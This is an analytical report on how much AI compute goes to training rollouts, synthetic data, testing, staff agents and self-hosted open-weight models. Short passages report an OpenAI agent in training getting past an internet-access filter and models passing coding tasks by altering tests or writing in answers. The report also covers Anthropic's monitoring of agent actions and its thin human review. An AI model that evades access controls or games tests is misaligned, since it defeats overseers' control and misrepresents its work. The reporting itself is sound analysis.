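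Beam's rollouts would look much smaller than its pretraining if measured in tokens. Reflection doesn't publish their average length, but in its speed tests with recorded coding sessions, the full-precision model generated about 120 tokens a second per chip. At that speed, the 8,576 chips that Reflection reserved for generation at the peak would have produced about 2.5 trillion tokens in four weeks. This rough estimate is about a tenth of the 23.8 trillion tokens in Beam's pretraining, which took much less chip time.

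Inference can be a small share of training compute, as it was for Olmo 3. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model took about 40,700 chip-days. A later reinforcement-learning run, which produced an improved version, used 224 chips for 21 days, or about 4,700 chip-days. Even with five-sixths of that run going to generation, inference made up under 10 per cent of the two stages' combined compute. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) records 763 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning out of about 53,000, though this excludes tests, retries and discarded runs.

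The largest developers have probably moved towards Beam's end of the range. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that most language models used to get about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. New methods then made post-training far more worthwhile, and OpenAI concentrated on it for GPT-5. Training agents takes especially long rollouts. In *CUA-Gym* (2026), which trained models to operate a computer, one run took about 61,440 GPU-hours, and the training chips were often idle until rollouts finished.

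Even a developer's own logs may leave out the inference done during training. *Planner-R1* (2025) notes that the training software VERL reports utilisation only for the step that updates the parameters, so a total calculated from that figure would exclude every rollout.

### Synthetic data

Developers also run models to write training text. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens for Trinity Large's pretraining data. About 6.5 trillion of them were web text that a model had rephrased.

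The chip time this takes depends mainly on the size of the model that writes the text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes a dataset of 486 billion tokens that a 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote in about 14,700 H100-hours. At that speed, 8 trillion tokens would take about 240,000 H100-hours. A 70-billion-parameter model used for an earlier dataset produced tokens about 30 times more slowly, so it would need over 7 million H100-hours for the same 8 trillion. For comparison, pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took just under a million H100-hours.

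The same rule for counting operations applies here, except that the model that generates the text and the model trained on it may be different sizes. If a 70-billion-parameter model generates text for a 7-billion-parameter one, it uses 140 billion operations per token, while training the smaller model once on that token takes 42 billion. Generation is then 77 per cent of the total. If the developer trains four 7-billion-parameter models on the same text, generation's share falls to 45 per cent.

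Measured shares vary as widely. In *It's All Training*, generation took 10,804 GPU-hours, or 67 per cent of the total, and training took 4,936. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), producing the synthetic data, including training the model that wrote it, took 27 per cent of the GPU-hours for a 400-million-parameter model and 19 per cent for one nearly three times as large.

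Models also build practice environments for reinforcement learning. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports that a model used about 223,000 tokens, most of them input, to build one.

Some synthetic data generation counts as customer usage. The GPU-hours in *It's All Training* exclude calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote some of the early training examples. For Google, those calls came from an outside user who could complain or switch to another model, even though the output was used to train someone else's model. An analyst adding up several developers' figures should count such calls once, as customer use of the model that answered them.

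### Grading and testing

Grading can take almost no compute or more than the work being graded. In the first reinforcement-learning stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, scoring took 0.003 hours over 150 rounds. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) used a model to judge pairs of answers written by a smaller model. For one dataset, the smaller model wrote 24 million tokens and the judge wrote 1,313 million, about 55 times as many. At commercial prices, writing the answers would have cost $16 and judging them $1,053. Reflection limited the compute used for grading Beam by showing its judge only the final code changes from rollouts that had already passed automatic tests.

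Developers test models repeatedly during training, and each test takes a lot of compute when the model reasons at length. For Olmo 3, one stage of post-training took 36 hours of training, followed by about 12 hours of evaluating and merging the candidate models. Repeated attempts at each problem add to the compute required. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), one run of a set of 500 maths problems took about 55 GPU-hours, while a test with 256 attempts at each problem from four years of a maths competition took about 1,012.

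Agents use far more tokens. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026) tested nine models on simulated drug research, with 60 attempts each. The tests used 149 million input tokens and 9.5 million output tokens, or about 294,000 tokens per attempt. If a developer ran 500 such attempts on each of 100 saved versions of a new model, the testing would use nearly 15 billion tokens.

No large developer publishes enough data to add up the inference it uses for rollouts, synthetic data, grading and testing. In the first half of 2026, serving customers took at most 34 per cent of Anthropic's compute bill. If, for illustration, these other uses took between 10 and 55 per cent of research compute, roughly generation's share for Olmo 3 and Beam, customers would account for between 48 and 84 per cent of Anthropic's inference, before counting any use by its staff. Treating all of that inference as customer use could therefore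 overstate customer use by a factor of two.

### Whether training-time inference is usage

A customer's request and a training rollout use a chip in much the same way, but nobody wants the rollout's output for its own sake. For example, the model repairs a copy of a program, a test scores the repair, and the system deletes the copy. There is a good case that this isn't usage, just as hours in a flight simulator aren't flights. The rollout changes the model's parameters slightly, and that change affects people only when somebody uses the finished model.

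This choice makes a big difference to a token count. The hypothetical developer in the comparison of units had 10 per cent of its tokens outside customer feedback, and leaving out its training data and rollouts would cut that to about 2 per cent. Its share of compute outside customer feedback would still be 55 per cent, because chips running rollouts can't serve customers, whether or not the rollouts count as usage. An analyst should therefore include all of this inference in a compute estimate and give a token estimate both with and without it.

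The comparison with a simulator also assumes that rollouts stay inside their test environments. Some reach outside by design, as in Beam's training tasks that included web search, and others do so by accident. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India article *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

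A model can also learn bad habits from its rollouts. Reflection's staff knew a model might pass a coding task by changing the tests or writing in the expected answers, so they had the judge model look for such tricks and updated its instructions as new ones appeared. Reflection generated more than 100 million rollouts. Customers never saw them, and staff could have read only a small fraction, since one person reading a rollout a minute without a break would need about 190 years to read 100 million.

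## Measuring what laboratory staff and their agents use

AI developers also use their own models for everyday work. Unlike most rollouts, this work has a user, an employee who asked for it and may read the result. OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on such use in September 2026. Each company measured its own use with its own methods, and the headline figures are in working hours, dollars and numbers of agents instead of total tokens or chips.

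### OpenAI's research organisation

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers were using coding agents in mid-August. For every workday of human labour, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at OpenAI's API prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

An agent-workday measures running time, not output, so an agent that runs for eight hours and produces nothing usable still adds one. *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) notes that the 3.1 figure may sound like several extra researchers for each human one. Agents also work in parallel, so an engineer who runs four of them from nine to five adds four agent-workdays. OpenAI doesn't say whether running time includes waiting for an experiment to finish.

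OpenAI uses "researcher" to mean anyone in its research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. The figures cover most of these people's use of coding agents and exclude the rest of the company. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to present its staff as heavy users, since it sells the same kind of agent, and it has repeated the 3.1 figure in an essay about the work that businesses can now afford to give AI.

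Employees still correct these agents often. Over the six months before the report, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Much of the work is also important to OpenAI's next models. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. Technical help and monitoring of training runs have grown noticeably since then.

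### Estimating total spending from two percentiles

An analyst needs the mean to calculate total spending, but OpenAI gives only the median and the 90th percentile. The analyst can estimate the mean by assuming that spending follows a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithms of people's spending form a bell curve. This distribution often fits quantities such as income, where a few people have far more than everyone else.

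The two published figures are enough to determine the curve. On a bell curve, the 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations above the median, so the standard deviation of the logarithms, σ, is:

σ = ln(7,000 ÷ 600) ÷ 1.28 = 1.92

The mean of a lognormal curve is the median multiplied by e raised to the power σ²/2:

mean = $600 × e^(1.92² ÷ 2) ≈ $3,800 a day

That is more than six times the median. On this curve, the top 10 per cent of researchers account for 74 per cent of spending, and the top 1 per cent, or ten people in an organisation of 1,000, account for 34 per cent.

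The result therefore depends mostly on researchers above the 90th percentile, and OpenAI discloses only that they use more than $7,000 a day. The curve implies that one researcher in a thousand uses more than $220,000 a day. If OpenAI limited everyone to $20,000 a day, and the curve was otherwise right, the mean would fall to about $2,400. Without assuming any curve, an analyst can be sure only that the mean is at least $940, which it would be if half the researchers used nothing, four-tenths used $600 and one-tenth used $7,000.

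OpenAI's figure for agent time offers a rough check. At 3.1 agent-workdays, each researcher has about 25 agent-hours a day, so a mean of $3,800 implies about $150 per agent-hour. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a safety research project whose agents used roughly $18,000 of compute over 800 hours, or $22.50 an hour. The lognormal mean looks too high if the $18,000 is what Anthropic would charge a customer, but if it is Anthropic's own cost, the difference could be mostly profit margin. The two companies' agents may also have used very different models, so the check can't rule out either the $2,400 or the $3,800 estimate.

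The other missing number is how many researchers OpenAI has. The table uses three assumed numbers and 250 working days a year.

| Assumed researchers | Minimum mean ($940) | With a $20,000 limit ($2,400) | Lognormal curve ($3,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $0.24 billion | $0.60 billion | $0.95 billion |
| 2,000 | $0.47 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 4,000 | $0.94 billion | $2.4 billion | $3.8 billion |

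These are annual totals at the August rate of use. If agents ran as much at weekends and on holidays as on working days, the totals would be 46 per cent higher.

### Comparing the total with revenue and cost

The revenue share estimated from OpenAI's accounts implies revenue of about $13 billion in 2025. The lognormal total for 1,000 researchers, $0.95 billion, is about 7 per cent of that, but the comparison is misleading because the usage is from the following year. If OpenAI's annual revenue had tripled by August 2026, when the usage was measured, the total would be about 2.4 per cent of revenue, or nearly 10 per cent with 4,000 researchers.

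Even if the dates matched, the comparison would probably overstate the staff's share of use. It values every staff token at the API price, but free users pay nothing, and subscribers may use far more than their monthly fees would buy through the API.

API prices also overstate the cost to OpenAI of its staff's use, because they include a profit margin and have to cover research. In 2025 OpenAI earned about $2.90 for each dollar it reportedly spent on inference for paying users. Anthropic earned $6.84 per dollar of serving cost in the first half of 2026. If OpenAI's cost is between a third and a seventh of its API price, $0.95 billion of staff use costs it roughly $140 million to $330 million. That is 1 to 3 per cent of the $10.6 billion OpenAI paid Microsoft for research in 2025. With 4,000 researchers, the share would be 5 to 12 per cent. OpenAI's spending on compute has probably grown since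 then, which would lower these percentages.

API prices can still be useful when a developer has more demand than its chips can serve. An employee's request may then displace one that a customer would have paid for, so the price is roughly the revenue the developer gives up. To divide up the developer's compute, though, an analyst needs the cost of serving the requests.

Staff use also shouldn't be added to the research shares calculated from developers' accounts. For Anthropic, the estimate of at least 66 per cent already includes internal use, so an estimate of staff use measures only the part of that share that comes from staff and their agents.

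### Anthropic's agents

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. Anthropic's figure comes from a blog post of 17 September. It excludes agents on other platforms and doesn't measure how busy each agent was.

At $22.50 per agent-hour, the cost in the safety project, 30,000 agents running all month would use about $500 million of compute. Anthropic's compute bill averaged $3.3 billion a month in the third quarter, so these agents would account for about 15 per cent of it. This estimate is very rough, because it applies the cost of one experiment to all of Anthropic's agents. The $18,000 may have paid for the experiments the agents ran as well as their inference. If the typical agent cost a fifth as much, the share would be 3 per cent.

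Anthropic also runs an online monitor that checks every action on the platform before the agent carries it out, and the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August. If those were all the decisions made that month, each agent averaged about one every 80 seconds. That is slow for software, so either many agents spent much of their time waiting or the analysis covered only a sample.

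This is the closest thing to a published count of consequential decisions inside a developer, though it probably includes trivial actions. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or at least 21,000 decisions. There is no matching count for customers' agents, so we can't convert the figure into a share.

People on the monitoring team look at few of these actions. A second system reviews agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to human reviewers. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flag rate at one or two per 1,000 transcripts, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. The employees who start the agents also see results, but there are too many transcripts for them to read most of them closely.

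### What it means for Claude to lead 26 per cent of research

Anthropic's post reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. This figure is based on a scale that Epoch AI devised, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that at AL3, AI does large chunks of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the level called "leads", it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August, more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

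Anthropic rated its work using internal records, including Slack messages. It acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for this and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. Another company that applied the same scale to its own records could get a different number.

More importantly for an estimate of usage, 26 per cent is a share of research work, not of tokens or compute. One agent might lead a short task with a few thousand tokens, while another uses billions collaborating on a difficult bug. So an analyst can't multiply Anthropic's compute bill by 26 per cent to estimate how much compute its agents use.

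The same post reports that in a sample week in July, safety work used about 6 per cent of the compute for AI research and development, and about 12 per cent of the compute for AI-driven research and development. If the AI-driven work is a subset of the whole, it can't have used more than about half of the research compute, because its safety work alone would then have exceeded the total for all safety work. Anthropic must have measured the AI-driven part to calculate the 12 per cent, and publishing that amount would remove much of the guesswork above. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the 6 and 12 per cent as spending on safety monitoring, but Mint and Raj both describe them as compute for safety work more generally.

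Anthropic also counts merged code, which is a possible proxy for consequential decisions. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. This figure covers only work inside Anthropic and can't be compared with the code that customers merge. The company also warns that lines of code measure quantity over quality.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining some of Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this would keep confidential information from helping other developers. Readers therefore lack the data they would need to repeat the assessment.

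The assessment does show that staff also use models that aren't on sale. Anthropic had built several unreleased models in the preceding six months, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that these models accounted for much of the acceleration METR found. Employees using the most capable one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. These estimates, from informal Slack polls and interviews, are also self-reported, and a twelvefold gain in output doesn't imply any particular amount of compute.

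### Why Meta's staff tokens are mostly customer use

Meta seems to offer the direct token count that OpenAI and Anthropic don't provide. In April 2026 the news site The Information revealed an internal leaderboard that tracked AI use by more than 85,000 Meta employees. According to 张's *Meta从“催着用AI”变“管着用AI”，扎克伯格承认犯错*, they had used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, and the count later rose to 73.7 trillion, or about 2.4 trillion a day. An analyst might add all these tokens to the narrow count, since the users worked for a company that develops AI.

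That would probably be a mistake, because most of the tokens seem to have come from other companies' models. Fortune (2026) reports that the leaderboard was called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's model. Clubic's *Chez Meta, les employés préféraient l'IA d'un concurrent* says that Meta's engineers relied heavily on Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini instead of Meta's own Llama models. Clubic's evidence, which includes the leaderboard's name, is thin, but a later company memo is more convincing. Meta warned staff in the memo that internal AI use would cost billions of dollars in 2026, and said it wanted to move them from outside tools such as Claude to its own coding assistant, MetaCode (The Decoder's *Meta shifts from "tokenmaxxing" to token managing*).

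When a Meta engineer uses Claude, Meta is Anthropic's customer, and it was preparing to put pressure on its suppliers. It planned token budgets for 2027 and was building a central dashboard partly to help it negotiate with them. The Claude tokens its engineers use therefore belong in neither count. Tokens from Meta's own models do belong in the narrow count, but an analyst can't tell how many there were because no public breakdown by model exists.

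The total is also a poor measure of useful work. The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* reports that some employees left agents running for hours to improve their ranking. Developers who spoke to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* described "massive waste" and throwaway work by people near the top of the leaderboard. The same newsletter calculates that 60.2 trillion tokens would cost $900 million at Anthropic's API prices, or about $15 per million tokens. That rate is probably too high for agents that mostly reread cached text.

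Still, the leaderboard shows how unevenly people use agents. The top user used 281 billion tokens in 30 days, about 400 times the average. At $15 per million tokens, that is $140,000 a day, so the very high daily figures that the lognormal curve implies for a few OpenAI researchers are at least possible. But Meta's top user was one of 85,000 people, some of whom were competing to waste tokens.

If Meta's engineers switch to MetaCode, and it runs on Meta's own models, their use will move into the narrow count. They could do the same work with the same number of tokens, but they would no longer be customers that Anthropic could lose.

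## Sizing self-hosted open-weight use

The developer of an open-weight model gets no record when others run it themselves, whether a law office sorts letters on its own machine or a bank uses a hundred rented chips. Nobody else outside those organizations can meter the requests either. The published figures instead measure traces that the models leave elsewhere, such as file downloads and publicly reachable servers. Before converting a trace into tokens or chips, an analyst has to work out what it measures and whether it overstates or understates use.

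### Routed traffic is hosted traffic

The best-known figures on open-weight models come from routing platforms. One, OpenRouter, lets programmers send requests to more than 300 models. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed over 100 trillion tokens of its traffic, mostly from the year to November 2025. They worked for OpenRouter and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Their records included each request's model, time and number of tokens, but not its text. Open-weight models' share of the tokens grew to about a third by late 2025. Chinese open-weight models averaged 13 per cent over the year and reached nearly 30 per cent in some weeks.

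The share has roughly doubled since then. Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, puts it at 69.1 per cent of the tokens he could classify in a mid-2026 snapshot. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, reports that Chinese open models alone went from "a small fraction" of usage in March to more than half. That level is believable, but such a fast rise is doubtful because Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), which counted only the nine largest vendors, already put Chinese open-weight developers above half in mid-April.

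Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, runs a similar service called AI Gateway and publishes a monthly index of its traffic. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that open-weight models' share of the gateway's tokens rose from 11 per cent in April 2026 to 29 per cent in June. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that they reached 36 per cent of tokens and 8.6 per cent of spending in July. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* puts their share of tokens at 62 per cent on 22 August and about half over two months, and warns against treating one gateway as the whole market.

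All of this is hosted use. When a programmer uses OpenRouter to reach a DeepSeek model, the request runs on chips that DeepSeek or a hosting company controls, and the programmer can switch to another provider. Vercel's shares of tokens and spending are even further from self-hosting, because they count only four Chinese developers (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai) serving their own models, and these developers lose income when a customer leaves. Vercel's 36 per cent is therefore ordinary customer use and belongs in neither the narrow nor the broad count.

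Hosted use may rise because self-hosting falls. If DeepSeek cuts its prices, a firm that runs a DeepSeek model on its own server may switch the server off and buy tokens instead. An analyst who assumed that self-hosting grows in line with routed traffic would then estimate that self-hosting had grown when it had fallen.

### Biases in the routed shares

Routed shares are also a poor guide to hosted use in general. Large buyers often go straight to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and Tunguz, in *model release exhaustion*, points out that this traffic is not in OpenRouter's rankings. Converting the share into tokens and comparing it with a wider total corrects for this. Vercel says its gateway handles tens of trillions of tokens a month. If it handled 50 trillion in July, the open-weight part was 18 trillion, or about 0.6 trillion a day. Google's API alone handled about 23 trillion a day that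 spring.

Routing platforms also attract people who shop by price. Vercel's customers can change models by editing one line of code, and DeepSeek's V4 Flash, the most-used model on Vercel's gateway in July, cost a sixteenth of the gateway's average price per token. Measuring by spending corrects for this but gives cheap models very little weight, so it makes sense to report both usage and spending.

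Free promotions can also inflate the counts. If a developer gives a new model away for a month, people will run jobs on it that they would never have paid for. This wouldn't show up in Vercel's spending figures, because they value every request at the developer's list price. The best check is how much traffic remains after the offer ends.

A few heavy applications can account for a large share of tokens. Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* (2026) list the ten models that the most teams used between mid-August and mid-November. None is named DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM or MiniMax, and the tenth model reached only 7 per cent of teams. Each model in those families therefore reached at most 7 per cent of teams, although open-weight models had recently been processing a third or more of the tokens. The most likely explanation is that a few teams send a lot of traffic. The open-weight share is smaller when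 measured by customers instead of tokens. In June, about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production, whoever hosted it.

People also use self-hosted models for different work than they do open-weight models on OpenRouter. Aubakirova and colleagues found that more than half of open-weight use on OpenRouter was roleplay and storytelling, but a bank that keeps a model on its own machines for privacy probably uses it for something else.

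Researchers disagree about how much weight to give such data. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, rejected OpenRouter as a measure of open-model use because its users and models are limited and its figures favour models that have no API elsewhere. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, found that the usage data they had, including OpenRouter's, followed the same trends as downloads. But their figures for Meta's Llama models support the more skeptical view. Llama fell from 37.4 per cent of open-weight tokens on OpenRouter in January 2025 to zero a year later, counting only each month's ten most-used open models, yet it was still the base for about a tenth of new model adaptations. Many of the people adapting Llama may well run it on machines whose usage routers don't record.

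### How Hugging Face counts a download

Most people who self-host a model download it from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish model files. The site's download counts are the closest thing to a worldwide record of self-hosting, but they measure requests for files, and one request can lead to almost any amount of use.

A published model usually consists of several files, so Hugging Face counts a download only when it receives a request for one particular file, normally a small settings file, according to its *Models Download Stats*. A request that only checks the file's details also counts as a download. For models in GGUF, a format popular on personal computers, the site counts every model file, so someone who copies a whole collection of GGUF versions adds several downloads at once.

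Download counts don't measure how much a model is used. If a bank downloads a model once, copies it to 50 servers and answers a million requests a day with it, Hugging Face records one download. An automatic test that fetches a small model every time a programmer changes a line of code may add thousands of downloads a month, even though nobody reads the output. For example, Longpre and colleagues report that the tests for vLLM, a popular program for running models, automatically download OPT-125M, an old model that hardly anyone uses for real work.

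Software Mansion's documentation page *Function* describes a command that app makers can use to raise the download count when their app fetches one of the company's models. This may record real installations on phones, but the user might never open the feature. All-time counts can also fall from one day to the next, as users noticed in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, where one suggested treating the drops as revisions.

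Hugging Face's download counts also miss a lot of use. Lambert and Brand note that people get models from other sites, such as ModelScope, and that cloud companies keep their own copies. A customer who runs one of those copies may add nothing to Hugging Face's total.

The best correction is to count people instead of requests. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the public figures don't do this, but organisations on its most expensive plan can buy anonymised logs of each request for their models. A developer with these logs could separate full downloads from quick checks and estimate how many users it has. It still wouldn't learn how much the model was used after being downloaded.

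Longpre and colleagues had better data than the public has, and several of them worked at Hugging Face. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads. For much of their analysis, they also excluded downloads of models more than a year old, because old software keeps fetching old models automatically. This last filter removes some real use, since a company may keep using a model for years if it works.

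### Whose models people download

The choice of method changes the ranking of countries as well as the total. The table compares Longpre and colleagues' download shares for models created between August 2024 and August 2025 with shares calculated from Lambert and Brand's totals for November 2023 to March 2026.

| | Longpre and colleagues | Lambert and Brand |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All kinds, including image models | About 1,500 prominent language models |
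| Repeated downloads | One per user per day | Counted, with unusual spikes removed from older data |
| China | 17% | 56% |
| United States | 16% | 35% |
| Europe | About 5% | 8% |
| Individuals and online communities | 58% | No separate category |

Lambert and Brand's shares are based on 2.04 billion downloads. They also give a total of over 3 billion for the models they track, and don't fully explain the difference. Removing download spikes probably accounts for some of it.

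Most of the disagreement about China comes from deciding who gets credit for a copy. A model's original files are often too large for an ordinary computer, so volunteers and small companies make smaller, quantised versions that store each parameter less precisely. If a student downloads a quantised copy of Alibaba's Qwen from a community account, the table's first column credits the community. Longpre and colleagues also ran the analysis crediting the original developer, and they consider both choices valid. The choice doesn't affect estimates of total use, as long as the analyst doesn't count copies twice.

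Qwen models had 942 million downloads by March 2026, nearly twice as many as Llama, according to Lambert and Brand. Qwen added 153.6 million in February, while the next eight developers together added 71.2 million. Small models explain much of this lead. Six Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or fewer had as many downloads that month as all the models of six other developers, including OpenAI and Mistral. About three-quarters of the downloads in the study were of models with under 10 billion parameters.

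A download count exaggerates how much compute self-hosting uses. Generating a token with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about a ninth as many operations as with a 70-billion-parameter model. An analyst should sort downloads by model size before converting them into compute.

Downloads are also concentrated in a few models. About 44,000 models, or 1.5 per cent of those on Hugging Face, account for 99.2 per cent of downloads, theCUBE Research reports. About 200 models account for nearly half, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, so a careful study of those 200 would cover almost half of all downloads. Counting adaptations is much less useful. A Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research lists 151,448 models derived from Qwen, but many of these may be experiments that one person ran once.

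### Signs of local use

Some downloads are more likely than others to end up on a private machine. The account lmstudio-community repackages models for LM Studio, an app for running them on a personal computer, and mlx-community does the same for Apple computers. Longpre and colleagues found that lmstudio-community had 16.4 per cent of downloads of recent models and mlx-community had 2.6 per cent, so probably at least about a fifth of those downloads were for local use. But a download shows only that someone meant to run a model, and people often try a new one briefly and then go back to ChatGPT.

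Internet scans find models that are actually running. Ollama is a free program that lets people run models on their own machines and send them requests over a network. It doesn't require a password. In a standard installation, only the computer it runs on can reach it, but another common way of installing it can open it to the whole internet. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned every address in IPv4, the internet's older address system, daily for a year to find these open servers.

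They found 10,473 servers on the first day, in February 2025, and 16,059 on the last. Over the year they saw 152,137 different addresses, more than nine times the final daily count. About a quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day, and a tenth appeared on 90 days or more. The yearly total overstates the number of servers, because one machine can change its address several times. Xu and colleagues also cite an industry count of more than 175,000. To compare it with the daily figure, an analyst would need to know how long the scanners spent collecting addresses.

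The daily count is a good minimum for the number of Ollama servers, but the true number is almost certainly much higher. A scan misses every server behind a firewall, which is where a competent bank would keep its own, and every laptop running Ollama with its default settings. It also misses other programs, such as vLLM, which suits large companies better. IPv6, the newer address system, is far too large to search completely. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) reports a search among devices at the edge of that network, such as home routers, that confirmed one exposed Ollama server, but it warns against concluding that there are hardly any others.

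Estimating the total number of servers from a scan requires knowing what fraction of them owners leave open, which no one has measured. If 1 in 100 Ollama servers were open, there would have been 1.6 million in total in February 2026. If 1 in 1,000 were open, there would have been 16 million. A scan also doesn't measure use, because the servers list the models they hold but not the tokens they process.

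The scan shows where people self-host. For the 43 per cent of addresses with a registered name, Xu and colleagues could often tell who ran the network, and cloud and hosting companies accounted for 57 per cent of these. Much self-hosting therefore happens on rented machines in data centres. Some of those machines use chips already counted in the world total, so it is possible to set a limit on this use.

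Surveys can reach companies that run models behind firewalls, but they usually ask only whether a company uses open-weight models, not how much. A yes could mean one engineer with a laptop or a fraud-detection system that checks every payment in the country, and many respondents won't distinguish a model they host from one they rent by the token. Intelligibberish's *Open Source AI Wins* (2026) reports that over 30 per cent of Fortune 500 companies have verified Hugging Face accounts. This is weaker evidence, since an account shows interest and the company may only be publishing its own models. A useful survey would ask how many chips a company has reserved for open-weight models and what fraction of the day they are busy. It would also have to include enough very large firms, since a handful of them could use more than all the others combined.

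Hardware sales figures, by contrast, include the large buyers but are weak evidence of how the hardware is used. A company that buys a server with eight AI chips may use it to run Qwen, train its own model or simulate car crashes. Sales of gaming cards are even less informative. The best figures would be sales of servers with an open-weight model already installed, although some buyers will wipe the model and others will install one on a server sold without it.

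In China, many companies and public bodies prefer to keep systems on their own premises. Subtracting the public clouds' token total for 2025 from the national total gives a rough upper limit on use in these private installations. The difference averages about 53 trillion tokens a day, but it includes free apps, which might account for nearly all of it. It isn't clear whether the authorities can count tokens on a machine that never connects to the internet. If they can't, use in private installations could exceed this limit.

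### From downloads to tokens

Downloads are the only trace with worldwide monthly figures, so they are the natural starting point for an estimate of tokens:

tokens per day = downloads per month × share that start an installation × months in use × tokens per installation per day

An installation here is a copy of a model that somebody runs regularly. If downloads are steady, the number of installations in use at any time is the number of new installations each month multiplied by the number of months they last.

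Lambert and Brand's figures for Qwen and the next eight developers add up to 225 million downloads in February 2026, an unusually busy month because Alibaba had just released Qwen3.5. The other three inputs are assumptions. In the low case, nearly all downloads are automatic, and the few real users ask their model a handful of questions a day. In the middle and high cases, a personal installation processes 100,000 tokens a day, about enough for the law office to sort 50 letters of 2,000 tokens each. Some installations are company servers, which process 100 million tokens a day.

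| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads per month | 225 million | 225 million | 225 million |
| Share that start an installation | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Months in use | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Installations in use | 225,000 | 6.75 million | 135 million |
| Company servers | None | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| Average tokens per installation per day | 10,000 | 1.1 million | 10.1 million |
| **Tokens per day** | **2.25 billion** | **7.4 trillion** | **1,360 trillion** |

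The high estimate is about 600,000 times the low one. It is more than twice the combined published totals for Google and all of China in mid-2026, so at least one of its assumptions must be badly wrong, though none looks absurd alone. Perhaps one download in ten leads to regular use, and a company that has gone to the trouble of installing a model might well keep it for six months.

The share of downloads that start an installation widens the range by a factor of 100, the months in use by a factor of 6, and the tokens per installation by a factor of about 1,000. This last factor is almost entirely due to company servers, which in the middle case are 1 per cent of installations but process 91 per cent of the tokens. If they were 0.1 per cent of installations, the middle estimate would fall from 7.4 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion.

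The scan of Ollama servers found about 16,000 open servers in February 2026. For the middle case to be right, about one installation in 420 would have to be an open Ollama server, and for the low case, one in 14. The low case looks doubtful because the default settings keep a server closed, but the scan doesn't rule out the other two.

### What the hardware allows

Chips give a firmer limit, because each can process only so many tokens a day. Suppose a company runs a model that uses 30 billion parameters for each token. At 2 operations per parameter, each token takes 60 billion operations. An H100 is rated at about 2 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second. At 10 per cent of that speed, the figure assumed earlier for generating text, it can process about 3,300 tokens a second, or 288 million a day.

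A company server that processes 100 million tokens a day would therefore keep one H100 busy about 35 per cent of the time. If the letters or payments must stay on the company's own machine, the company can't lend the chip to anyone else overnight, so self-hosting takes up the whole chip. The middle case, with 67,500 company servers, then needs 67,500 H100-equivalents, or 0.4 per cent of the roughly 16 million running worldwide at the end of 2025.

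The high case would need 13.5 million H100-equivalents. Only about 9.9 million were running outside the five largest American developers, and many of those were used for selecting advertisements or by Chinese developers and cloud customers. The high case is therefore impossible unless most of its company servers use hardware that the world total doesn't count, such as gaming cards. A business handling 100 million tokens a day would usually buy more suitable hardware.

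Even if self-hosting had used all 9.9 million chips, it could have processed at most about 990 trillion tokens a day at this rate of use. With a tenth of the chips, a generous allowance given everything else that runs there, self-hosting would have processed 99 trillion tokens a day and used about 6 per cent of the world's running AI chips. This limit lowers the top of the token range by more than a factor of ten, but the top is still about 44,000 times the low estimate.

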